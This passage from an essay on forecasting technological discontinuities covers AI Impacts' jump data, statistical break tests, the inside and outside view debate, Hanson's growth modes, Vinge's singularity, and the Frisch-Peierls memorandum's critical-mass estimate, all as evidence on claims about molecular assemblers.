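| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
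| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large robust jump in any year. At that rate, someone following one trend for fifty years would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing one. But these jumps produced on average 14 percent of a trend's total progress, so they mattered more than the yearly rate suggests.

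Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an AI Impacts page, had called jumps of more than about ten years' progress rare on "natural and desirable metrics". The two statements are easier to reconcile given what the study measured. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a product feature, such as the size of a ship, that is usually not the main reason people want the product. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less robust ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Only three measures came close to the overall value of a technology, including its costs, and none of them showed a jump. Grace warns that these three were the hardest to measure, so the researchers may have missed some jumps.

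Several of the large jumps happened because a technology had to cross a threshold before it counted towards a record. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. It would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But it lacked the range, and aeroplanes improved for another sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record. By the time one could make the crossing, it was about four times as fast as a liner, so the years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once.

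A similar argument makes a jump from assemblers plausible. Laboratories could improve molecular tools for decades without making any household goods cheaper, because a tool that places one atom a minute can't compete with a factory. If the tools kept improving until they could compete, they might by then be improving much faster than ordinary factories. This mechanism supports Clemmensen and Artym better than their feedback argument does. But it still requires molecular tools to be far ahead when they enter the market, and Hanson's cheap desktop factories could prevent that by lowering prices first.

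### The bomb, the cable and the superconductor

In the eleven centuries before 1945, the best explosive went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to slightly less than twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats the earlier progress as exponential and estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. A straight line through the same two points would give 3.8 million years, and leaving out the earliest gunpowder still gives more than 3,000. The exact number is therefore not very informative, but the jump is large on any sensible trend.

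The same bomb was not a breakthrough in cost. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, counting only the cost of making one more bomb. Dividing the cost of the whole Manhattan Project among the first nine bombs gives $111,000 per ton. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, but the comparison is rough because that price leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. Nuclear weapons later became far cheaper, at perhaps $400 per ton of TNT equivalent for a batch that the United States planned in 2013.

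AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hardest for improvements there and can usually find many small ones. If so, the price of household goods is among the measures least likely to change suddenly, which counts against the forecast that assemblers will quickly make goods almost free. But one weapon and a few uncertain prices are weak evidence for a general rule.

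Nuclear weapons changed military strategy within a few years, but they didn't have a comparable effect on how people worked or what they bought. Nuclear power stations took longer and competed with coal from the start. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes the jump from earlier weapons to nuclear ones from the chain reaction inside a nuclear weapon. A pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds fissile material, and it would do so even if engineers had spent two centuries building slightly better piles. In a comment reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, she says that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it.

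The doubling arithmetic from 1996 describes growth in the quantity of machines. One gram of factories grows into a million tonnes, but the design of the machines stays the same. To find a discontinuity in the technology, one would compare the first self-copying factory with the best factory of the year before, for example by how long each takes to produce its own weight in equipment. Proof that the stock of machines will grow explosively would not show how those two factories compare.

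The telegraph cable of 1858 had less immediate effect than a 2,085-year discontinuity might suggest. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took about sixteen hours to send, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within six weeks. A lasting one opened in 1866, after several failed attempts and much fundraising by the American businessman Cyrus Field, and was a further discontinuity of 1,335 years. It changed how merchants traded by letting them learn prices across the ocean on the same day instead of waiting more than a week.

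The jump in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, was large but had the least effect of the three. From their discovery in 1911 to 1986, the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin (K) a year, where kelvins are degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 a ceramic raised the record from about 35 K to 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* equates this to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate and finds that the record then rose by about 5.7 K a year. The new materials could work in liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than liquid helium. But they are brittle and hard to make into wire, and most hospital scanners still use the older metal ones.

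The fast progress also ended. In 2026 researchers in Texas reported a superconductor that works at 151 K under normal pressure. The previous record, 133 K, had stood since 1993, according to Sabine's Newsletter. The average gain was about 0.55 K a year, close to the rate before the jump. Grace had observed that jumps often come with a change in the growth rate, in 14 of the 15 trends that had a sharp change, and that a jump therefore makes further fast progress more likely. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. The superconductor record shows that even when she is right about the next few years, the faster rate may not last for decades. A later AI Impacts page lists similar stalls in other trends, including a 46-year stall in the height of the tallest structure that began in 1963.

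### Why the count is hard to interpret

The researchers went looking for jumps, so the 32 percent of trends with a large robust one does not show how common such jumps are among technologies in general. AI Impacts describes the figure as a loose upper bound. It could also be too low, because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest. The trends also overlap. Three of the twelve measure the height of structures in different ways, and all three are on the list because of the same pyramid. Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

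Overlapping measures can give very different answers. The Eiffel Tower of 1889 was a jump of nearly 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, because that record had barely moved since the Middle Ages. Among freestanding structures still standing at the time, it was a jump of 54 years, because fires and collapses had lowered that record and new cathedrals had recently been raising it again.

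Anyone determined to find a discontinuity can therefore keep trying narrower measures. AI Impacts gives the deliberately silly example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household discovered the cheapest shop. The researchers excluded measures like this but had no formal rule for choosing the others. Someone who wants to deny a discontinuity can search for a measure that stayed smooth. In the assembler dispute, one side could cite the speed of a factory and the other the price of shoes, and both figures could be correct. So the forecast has to name its measure before the event, as Hanson had asked.

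Some technologies that people remember as revolutions produced no clear jump. AI Impacts found that penicillin didn't advance the decline in American syphilis deaths by even ten years of progress at the previous rate. Those deaths had been falling fastest slightly before doctors could use penicillin widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 advanced the amount of cotton one worker could clean per day by perhaps 10 to 25 years, but the earlier data are too poor to make this estimate robust. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. Over two centuries, the faster rate would multiply production by about 25 instead of about 4, even though AI Impacts found no single jump it considered robust.

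The *Great Eastern*, by contrast, was a huge jump in size but a commercial failure, and nobody ever filled its cargo holds. So evidence that a machine will cause even a very large jump on some measure is weak evidence that it will transform the world, and the lack of a jump doesn't show that the world will stay the same.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, which were not compiled with discontinuities in mind. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, including aviation, printing, radar and transistors, which gives a base rate of 24 percent. He guessed that only 4 of those 12 would still look large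 and robust after a more thorough investigation, which would lower the rate to 8 percent.

Sempere also estimated how long it takes a technology to have its big jump. Excluding printing, and counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later, the average was 88 years, or roughly a 1 percent chance per year. But this average includes only technologies that eventually had a big jump. If the 38 others had each gone 150 years without one, the 11 remaining jumps would be spread over about 6,700 years of combined history, and the chance would be about 0.16 percent a year. Sempere makes a similar correction by multiplying the 1 percent by a chance of about 10 percent that a technology ever has a large robust jump, which gives 0.1 percent a year. This matches the AI Impacts figure, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the two studies define and count their cases very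 differently.

The most detailed criticism came from a member of the AI Impacts team. The team had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. Sempere thought seven of them probably had a big discontinuity, and the team had confirmed three, all large and robust. Three out of seven is 43 percent, so Sempere's guess of a third may be slightly low. Eight cases are far too few to settle this, because three out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent.

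The same critic pointed out that the list mixes broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow ones, such as condoms. A broad field contains many separate trends, so it is likely to have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere rechecked his data and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each group. This partly answers the objection, although he had decided by intuition which fields were broad. His list also includes perpetual motion machines, which have made no progress to measure. He put nanotechnology among the 18 with no discontinuity, but that result applies only to existing nanotechnology, not to assemblers.

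Another commenter rejected the whole exercise, arguing that a historian with enough archives, hindsight and variables can make anything look continuous, even a pandemic, because the number of cases follows a smooth curve. He thought it better to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. The arrival of large European ships was abrupt for the Aztecs, for example, even though shipbuilders had improved them gradually. Sempere replied that he hadn't explained jumps away like this. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, and he still counted it as a discontinuity, partly because it quickly made German submarines less effective.

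The commenter had a good point about what matters to a government or a worker, and Artym had a similar concern in 1996, when he thought twenty years was too short for institutions to adapt. But abruptness for a particular person or group can also be measured, by comparing how long the change takes with how long they need to respond. If a town needs ten years to replace a lost industry, a collapse over three years is abrupt for that town, whatever the curve looks like to an engineer. This measure would be a useful addition to years of progress.

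### How statisticians test for a break

AI Impacts let a researcher judge which jumps were robust. A statistician can make part of that judgment by calculating how far the next point should fall from the trend if the trend continues. Suppose 20 yearly values follow an exponential curve and typically miss it by about 10 percent. If the misses are independent and follow a bell curve, next year's value should fall within a factor of about 1.25 of the forecast 95 percent of the time, so a doubling would be very surprising. If the values typically miss by 50 percent, the range widens to a factor of about 2.5, and a doubling would be unremarkable. In both cases, if the curve rises by 2 percent a year, the doubling would equal 35 years of progress at the trend rate.

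A single surprising point doesn't show what happened to the trend. It might be a freak like the *Great Eastern*, a permanent shift to a higher level, or the start of faster growth. The standard way to look for a lasting break is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. The analyst fits one trend line to all the data, then fits separate lines to the data before and after the suspected break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. It uses the ratio

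*F* = [(*R*₁ − *R*₂)/*k*] / [*R*₂/(*n* − 2*k*)],

where *R*₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, *R*₂ is the sum around the two separate lines, *n* is the number of points, and *k* is the number of quantities needed to describe a line, which is two.

Suppose there are 40 yearly points, *R*₁ is 3.2 and *R*₂ is 2.5. Then *F* is 0.35/0.069, or about 5.0. If there were no break, *F* would exceed about 3.3 only 5 percent of the time, so this looks like a break.

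That threshold applies only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. If the analyst tried every possible date and kept the best one, a high *F* is more likely to arise by chance, and the threshold rises to about 5.9, which the same data do not reach. Someone who finds trends by searching for abrupt graphs has the same problem on a larger scale, because they have searched through measures as well as dates. Both thresholds also assume that errors in neighbouring years are unrelated. In technology data they are often related, because a lull or a burst of funding lasts several years, and the test then finds too many breaks.

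Fitting the second line requires data from after the break. Analysts searching for the date commonly exclude the first and last 15 percent of the series, because a line through two or three points can have almost any slope. With 40 years of data, they couldn't test for a break until it was about six years old. Other procedures track forecast errors as each new point arrives and signal a break when the total grows too large. These can shorten the delay, but they also work only after the change has begun. In 1944, the people who expected a weapon thousands of times stronger than TNT were relying on nuclear physics. A statistician could have run all these tests on the power of explosives since gunpowder and found no sign of such a weapon.

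## Can past cases decide a case said to have no precedent?

The physicists of 1944 could foresee a weapon that no study of past explosives would have led anyone to expect. A believer in assemblers can use this example to argue that records of past technologies help to forecast a new one only if the same causes are still at work. In every case on record, people had to build each new factory with tools and parts from other factories. An assembler could copy itself, which would remove this limit, so nobody could learn how fast assemblers would spread by studying steam engines or computers.

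Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an exchange on the Extropians' later chat list, objected that no past situation was similar enough to help forecast when AI will arrive. He wrote that forecasting from a record requires data close to what statisticians call independent and identically distributed, such as repeated rolls of one die. Anything looser is only an analogy, and people tend to choose their analogies after deciding on the answer.

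Hanson replied that one can do statistics on any set of cases. Some sets work better than others, but forecasts based on the details of a case are so often bad that even a crude comparison with other cases usually improves on them.

### Essays and Christmas shopping

Hanson was defending the outside view, in which a forecaster predicts a case from the record of cases judged similar. In the inside view, the forecaster uses a model of the case's own causes. The terms come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that when both are applied with equal skill, the outside view "is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate", according to a passage posted in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*.

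Yudkowsky's essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes some of the evidence for forecasting from past cases. People who planned in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a group that gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early. When researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it "1 day before deadline", so their own experience would have given them an accurate forecast.

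Yudkowsky accepts these results. He compares the students' case to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar ones. The next essay resembles past essays about as much as they resemble each other, and the same habits produce them all. He doubts that the lesson applies to an event that only loosely resembles a few past ones.

### Reference class tennis

*Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), a post by the LessWrong member taw, estimates the Singularity's probability from past cases. Taw puts the Singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Taw writes that this class is huge and has a success rate of 0 percent, so the Singularity deserves a very low probability.

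Hanson puts the same event in a different class. He counts a few occasions when economic growth became much faster, such as the beginnings of farming and industry. He concludes that another is likely and that the economy might then double within weeks.

Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". To show how easy it is to do, he offers his own class, which contains the origin of life and the moment when human design joined evolution as a source of complicated things. Judging by that class, anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. He says people will announce which class the event belonged to after it happens, but that this doesn't help them beforehand.

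A comment on *The Outside View's Domain*, another LessWrong post, argues in terms of probability that a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing which known facts about a case define its class and which to ignore. A home assembler, for example, fits three classes with different records. It is a cheaper way to make things, and those arrive all the time without upsetting the economy. It is also a machine that enthusiasts expected within about twenty years, and such machines often fail to appear. Finally, it is a self-copying system that lives on ordinary matter, and such systems have covered the planet.

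Taw and Hanson contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Taw counts beliefs, which helps to judge how much weight a prophet's conviction deserves, while Hanson counts events, which helps to judge how often the world changes. Farming and industry each made a new world, and Hanson says that such changes came with little warning. Big changes can therefore happen even if the people who prophesy them are nearly always wrong. And if a hundred independent prophecies have all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

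A reference class can leave out relevant evidence, as one exchange under taw's post shows. Before 1903, nobody had built a practical aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine, so a forecaster who looked only at past attempts would have thought both hopeless. But people could see birds flying, and they had strong reasons from physics to think perpetual motion impossible. Living cells are similar evidence that an assembler is possible, but they give no reason to expect one by a particular date, just as birds gave no reason to expect cheap air travel by a particular date.

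### Hanson's jumps in growth

Hanson's class deserves a closer look because it comes with numbers. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits curves to two million years of world product, which is the value of everything people produce in a year. He finds three periods, each with a fairly steady doubling time. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article he wrote in 2008, gives roughly these figures:

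| Period | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 230,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

He writes that another jump of similar size would make the economy double every "week to a month". His own figures imply slower growth, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is about three months. He adds that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of first leaving its normal range, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

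Hanson's estimates of when the next jump will come have varied. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians that it might come within about fifty years. An essay from the same month, summarised in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, instead models the supply of investment and estimates about a century and a half. The 2000 paper is right to claim only that history "weakly suggests" a jump within a century.

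The table has only two speed-ups. If they are independent draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the next one has a 50 percent chance of falling between about 36 and 420 times, which means a doubling time between two weeks and five months. A range with a 95 percent chance of containing it would run from almost no growth to a speed-up of several hundred million times.

The data are also rough. Hanson took them from a series in which the economist Brad De Long had joined estimates of world product to older estimates of population, so for most of those two million years the curve is largely a guess about how many people were alive. *A note on historical economic growth* adds that the same history could reflect continuous acceleration, in which case there were no separate jumps to count.

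Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, test Hanson's pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Climate or geography could have delayed farming. The ancient Greeks might have started a slower industrial revolution, or Europe might have had no large coal reserves and industrialized later. If the dates and speeds depended on such accidents, they are a poor guide to the next jump. This is a good objection to Hanson's dates, but a weaker one to the modest conclusion that growth has sped up enormously before and might do so again. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* calls a similar argument the "ignorance perspective", because it gives faster growth some probability without relying on any particular model of it.

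Hanson's pattern does not support the case for the assembler, even if all of it is accepted. In 2008 he still thought radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing capital cheaper. He expected the next jump to come from machines that replace human labour, since wages are about two thirds of income in rich countries.

### What happens to a trend when its causes change?

Yudkowsky's alternative to reference class tennis is what he calls the weak inside view, which is weak because it gives only the direction of a change. In 2008 he argued that nobody should extend a trend across a change in the causes that produced it. Someone who understands those causes well enough can say that progress should speed up, but not by how much or when.

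Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), his fullest account, describes a conversation he had with Ray Kurzweil in 2001. Kurzweil had a graph on which Moore's law continued at its usual pace past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same, since people had kept it up with brains that never got any faster, but by then the engineers might be running on the computers themselves.

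Suppose they are, and that each doubling still takes 18 months of thinking. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, then 4.5, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

If the engineers move to faster chips continuously instead of once per doubling, their speed *s*, measured against the speed they started with, follows

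d*s*/d*t* = (ln 2/18) *s*²,

with *t* in months, and becomes infinite after about 26 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe in infinite speed, and physical limits would stop the process first. The calculation is there to show that a naive extrapolation of the engineers' thinking gives a completely different answer from a naive extrapolation of the chips.

The same point holds in a less extreme case. If engineers thought a million times as fast as humans, they would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. Yudkowsky finds it hard to believe that a team of them would still need 18 months to produce the next chip, although he grants that experiments and manufacturing also take time.

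He compares this with the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the American central bank tried to lower unemployment by letting inflation rise, firms and workers began to expect inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists should model what people want and can do, because a pattern in economy-wide data may not hold after policy changes.

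Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the engineers got smarter. If each doubling took twice as much thinking as the last, the doubling time would stay at 18 months. Yudkowsky replies that human engineers should then have needed 18 months, then 36, then 72 for successive doublings, which isn't what happened.

This reply assumes that human thought was the main input. A commenter on his 2008 argument pointed out that engineers use computers to design the next computers, so each generation has had more machine help just to keep up the same pace. Thirty doublings in 45 years multiply computing power by about a billion. The engineers' computers improved by roughly that factor, while the number of engineers grew by much less. Moore's law alone can't show whether the extra computing was essential or merely convenient. Open Philanthropy adds that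 keeping up the pace is getting more expensive.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) had argued about the same thing on the Extropians list. Hanson noted that progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains got no faster, and that a century of faster computing had barely changed the rate of growth. Hal Finney answered that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. Hanson's facts count against a simple rule that faster processors mean faster growth, but they don't rule out growth speeding up once computers' share passes some threshold, since it had not yet done so.

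The commenter of 2008 also argued that people who planned on computers improving much faster or slower than Moore's law had failed, while people who just followed the graph had done well. His examples of failure were Ted Nelson's hypertext project, Xanadu, and a company that promised "hypercomputers". Yudkowsky answered that he was predicting a change in the causes while the commenter was extending the graph. He said he knew no systematic way to resolve such a disagreement, and the commenter knew of none either.

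Nelson's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people were designing the chips throughout. It shows that people are bad at second-guessing a trend while its causes stay the same, but not that the trend would continue if those causes changed. It is still a reason to distrust anyone's confidence in an explanation of what causes a trend.

Yudkowsky's rule lets us use some past trends and records to forecast the assembler's effects, but not others. The price of factory equipment depends on the labour and tools that go into it, so it would be a mistake to extend that price trend past the first self-copying factory. But records of how long engineers take to debug a new kind of machine, or how long regulators take to approve one, would still apply because the assembler would not change the kinds of people doing the work.

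### Does "incommensurable" protect the forecast?

A believer might reply that an assembler cannot be measured against any earlier technology, so no trend applies. But that would rule out the forecast along with the critic's historical evidence, because the forecast also depends on comparisons with the past. Calling the change fast means comparing its length with that of other changes, and "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" is a comparison too. Artym's forecast also used familiar terms, since his twenty years were ordinary years and his prediction that trade would stop was about the ordinary economy.

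Some kinds of performance lack a common scale. A lathe can't make a working molecular computer at any speed, so it makes no sense to ask how many lathes equal one assembler. But the two machines can still be compared by the time, energy, materials and money each needs to make something. AI Impacts could compare a telegraph cable with a steamship because both take a measurable time to deliver a message, even though only the ship can carry cargo.

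Energy is a good test because no invention can remove the need for it. By Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, an assembler would use more energy than making steel from ore, which takes roughly 20 megajoules per kilogram, and less than making aluminium, which takes roughly 200. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the energy for a kilogram of assembler goods would cost about $2.80, which is cheap for telephones but very expensive for bricks. An assembler might later make electricity cheaper, but then the forecast depends on the price of electricity, which has a long record.

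Output is a less reliable scale. World product combines different goods by price, but a product that didn't exist last year had no price last year. Finney suggested in 1998 that growth in world product might become a poor measure of progress if laboratories produced ideas much faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that this had been normal for a long time. He was probably right about the past, and the gap Finney described could be measured in years between invention and use. So if one scale fails, the forecast can usually be expressed on another.

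### Vinge's wall

In his 1993 essay on the Singularity, Vernor Vinge made a more radical claim than a break in trends. He argued that people would understand the world after superhuman intelligence about as well as goldfish understand ours, and described "an opaque wall across the future". For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson asked 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge responded. Anyone could join the debate on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

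Finney had already examined the animal comparison, using insects. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, so it avoids people who try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches predict human behaviour well enough to live off it. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about minds far beyond their own.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if Vinge was right and nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to influence how it turned out. The physicist Michael Nielsen said that an event is partly predictable unless people give every outcome the same probability, and that physics would still rule out some outcomes, such as faster-than-light signals.

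In the debate, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technology kept advancing for another few years, and the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. The second point is much weaker than the claim that the future is an opaque wall. Vinge also made predictions about that future, ranking a very hard takeoff as most likely and no Singularity at all second, though he called such bets foolish.

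Hanson gave up at this point. He had hoped to examine one definite argument, but he now thought Vinge's "singularity" just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans". He said Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come but wasn't willing to defend them. He said the same of Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology but, to Hanson's knowledge, had never publicly defended his private opinions about when it would come and how fast things would then change. The complaint had some merit, since exploratory engineering doesn't predict when a technology will arrive.

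### When does each view do better?

Research on experts suggests that their success depends mainly on the kind of problem. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, on which experts do well when a task repeats, gives them feedback and can be divided into parts, and badly when it is unique, involves human behaviour and gives no feedback. Forecasting an abrupt change caused by the first assembler has all three of these bad features, although the task can be divided into parts.

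The same authors distinguish grind from insight. Grind is work that will succeed with enough effort. Managers are often quite good at predicting how long it will take, as long as they aren't running the project themselves. Insight requires an unexpected idea, so nobody can schedule it. Finding the reactions for the first working factory may take insight, but growing a million tonnes of factories from it would mostly be grind.

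Records of dated predictions are discouraging. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 forecasts of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012 and found that experts' dates were as widely scattered as everyone else's. Over a third of the forecasts put the event 15 to 25 years ahead. Artym's forecast of twenty years for nanotechnology falls within the same range.

An outside view can also fail. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, expected significant progress on language and abstraction in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues think they were implicitly taking an outside view, because they had already solved many hard problems that looked similar. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took a different outside view, based on a pattern of early successes, lofty claims and unexpected difficulties, and correctly predicted that the optimism would fade. He knew far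 less about computers than the organisers did but chose a better reference class. Still, he was right for only a few decades, because computers now handle much of the ambiguous language he thought was beyond them.

Hanson later agreed with Yudkowsky that the inside and outside views are ends of a continuum. A forecaster can use both, taking starting odds from past cases and then adjusting them with a causal argument. AI Impacts found about a 5 percent chance of a large jump in a given trend over fifty years, which is odds of 1 to 19. To raise these to even odds, a causal argument would need a likelihood ratio of 19. Taw's failed prophets also had arguments that persuaded many people, so persuasiveness alone can't justify a ratio anywhere near 19. A calculation that hostile experts have tried and failed to refute could justify one that high, because false claims rarely survive such scrutiny.

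## Has an abrupt change ever been established in advance?

The best example of such a calculation is the one behind the atomic bomb. By the end of 1941, scientific committees in Britain and the United States had told their governments that some kilograms of a rare form of uranium would almost certainly explode with the force of more than a thousand tons of TNT. Nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and no trend in explosives pointed to the jump, which AI Impacts later measured as equal to 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

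### Rutherford's moonshine

Eight years earlier, on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist in the world, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine" (*The Times*, quoted in Today in Science History). According to Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, he was discussing experiments in which an accelerator fires protons at atoms, and he was right about those, because nearly all the protons miss and each one takes energy to fire. The Ashburton Guardian, a New Zealand newspaper, left out the kind of experiment and reported in *Splitting the Atom* (1933) that the hope of releasing atomic energy had proved to be moonshine.

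Rutherford's argument excluded only one method and didn't apply to a reaction that produces its own projectiles. Smalley's fat fingers objection was similarly limited, because it excluded only machines that steer every atom separately. But nobody in 1933 could have calculated that a bomb would work either, because physicists didn't discover the fission of uranium until December 1938. Their discovery was an example of the future knowledge that Popper said nobody can anticipate.

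### Six hundred grams

In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at the University of Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, but he didn't put any numbers into it. Around February 1940 Otto Frisch, another refugee physicist at Birmingham, asked him what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

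When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. But 99.3 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for this to continue. Some physicists hoped to solve this by slowing the neutrons with water. Frisch and Peierls (1940) answered in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that slow neutrons could never make a powerful bomb, because each takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to hit a nucleus, and by then the heat has blown the uranium apart. Pure uranium-235 would work with fast neutrons, and Frisch and Peierls calculated how much a bomb would need.

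1. They assumed that every collision causes fission and that a nucleus presents a target area, or cross-section, of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which physicists call 10 barns. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, a neutron would then travel 2.6 cm on average before hitting a nucleus.
2. With 2.3 new neutrons per fission, Peierls's formula gave a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm. In a smaller sphere, too many neutrons escape through the surface.
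3. A sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.
4. A fast neutron covers 2.6 cm in 2.6 billionths of a second, so the number of neutrons would grow as e^(*t*/τ), with τ about 4 billionths of a second.

The fourth step gives the speed of the feedback, which Clemmensen's argument about assemblers lacked. Frisch and Peierls derived it from the speed of a neutron and the distance between collisions. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. At this rate, one neutron multiplies to that number in 56τ, which is less than a quarter of a microsecond.

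They estimated the energy released before the sphere flies apart as

*E* = 0.2 *M* (*r*²/τ²)(√(*r*/*r*₀) − 1),

where *M* is the mass, *r* the radius and *r*₀ the critical radius. For a 4.7 kg sphere this gives about 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, or roughly 10,000 tons of TNT. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) points out that many copies of the memorandum misprint the formula by extending the square root over the "− 1". Anyone who tries the misprinted version on the same sphere gets more than twice the energy that Frisch and Peierls reported.

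### How the conclusion survived the error

The critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is about 46 kg, so the estimate was too low by a factor of 77. The 4.7 kg bomb in the memorandum would not have exploded. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the mistake mainly to the cross-section for fission by fast neutrons, which is about 1.2 barns, not the 10 that Frisch and Peierls used. They seem to have relied on a Paris measurement that counted every kind of collision, including those in which the neutron bounces off.

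They made a second mistake that partly cancelled the first. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) notes that they ignored scattering, although physicists already knew that it was common. Scattering helps a chain reaction because it turns back neutrons that would have escaped. If one corrects only the fission cross-section and the density, their method gives about 190 kg. The formula that Los Alamos used from 1943 includes scattering:

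*r*₀ = (π/√3) √(λ_f λ_t/(ν − 1)) × *f*.

Here λ_f is the average distance a neutron travels before causing fission (about 17 cm), λ_t is roughly the distance it travels before a collision deflects it substantially (about 4 cm), ν is the number of neutrons released per fission, and *f* is a correction of about 0.74. With modern values the formula gives 55 kg, close to the 46 kg from a detailed computer simulation.

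*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis "fundamentally sound" despite its low estimate of the critical mass. An aeroplane can carry 46 kg, so the larger figure made a bomb slower to produce but not impossible. Frisch and Peierls described a plant that would separate 100 grams a day, enough for their 600-gram critical mass in six days. The same plant would have needed about fifteen months for 46 kg.

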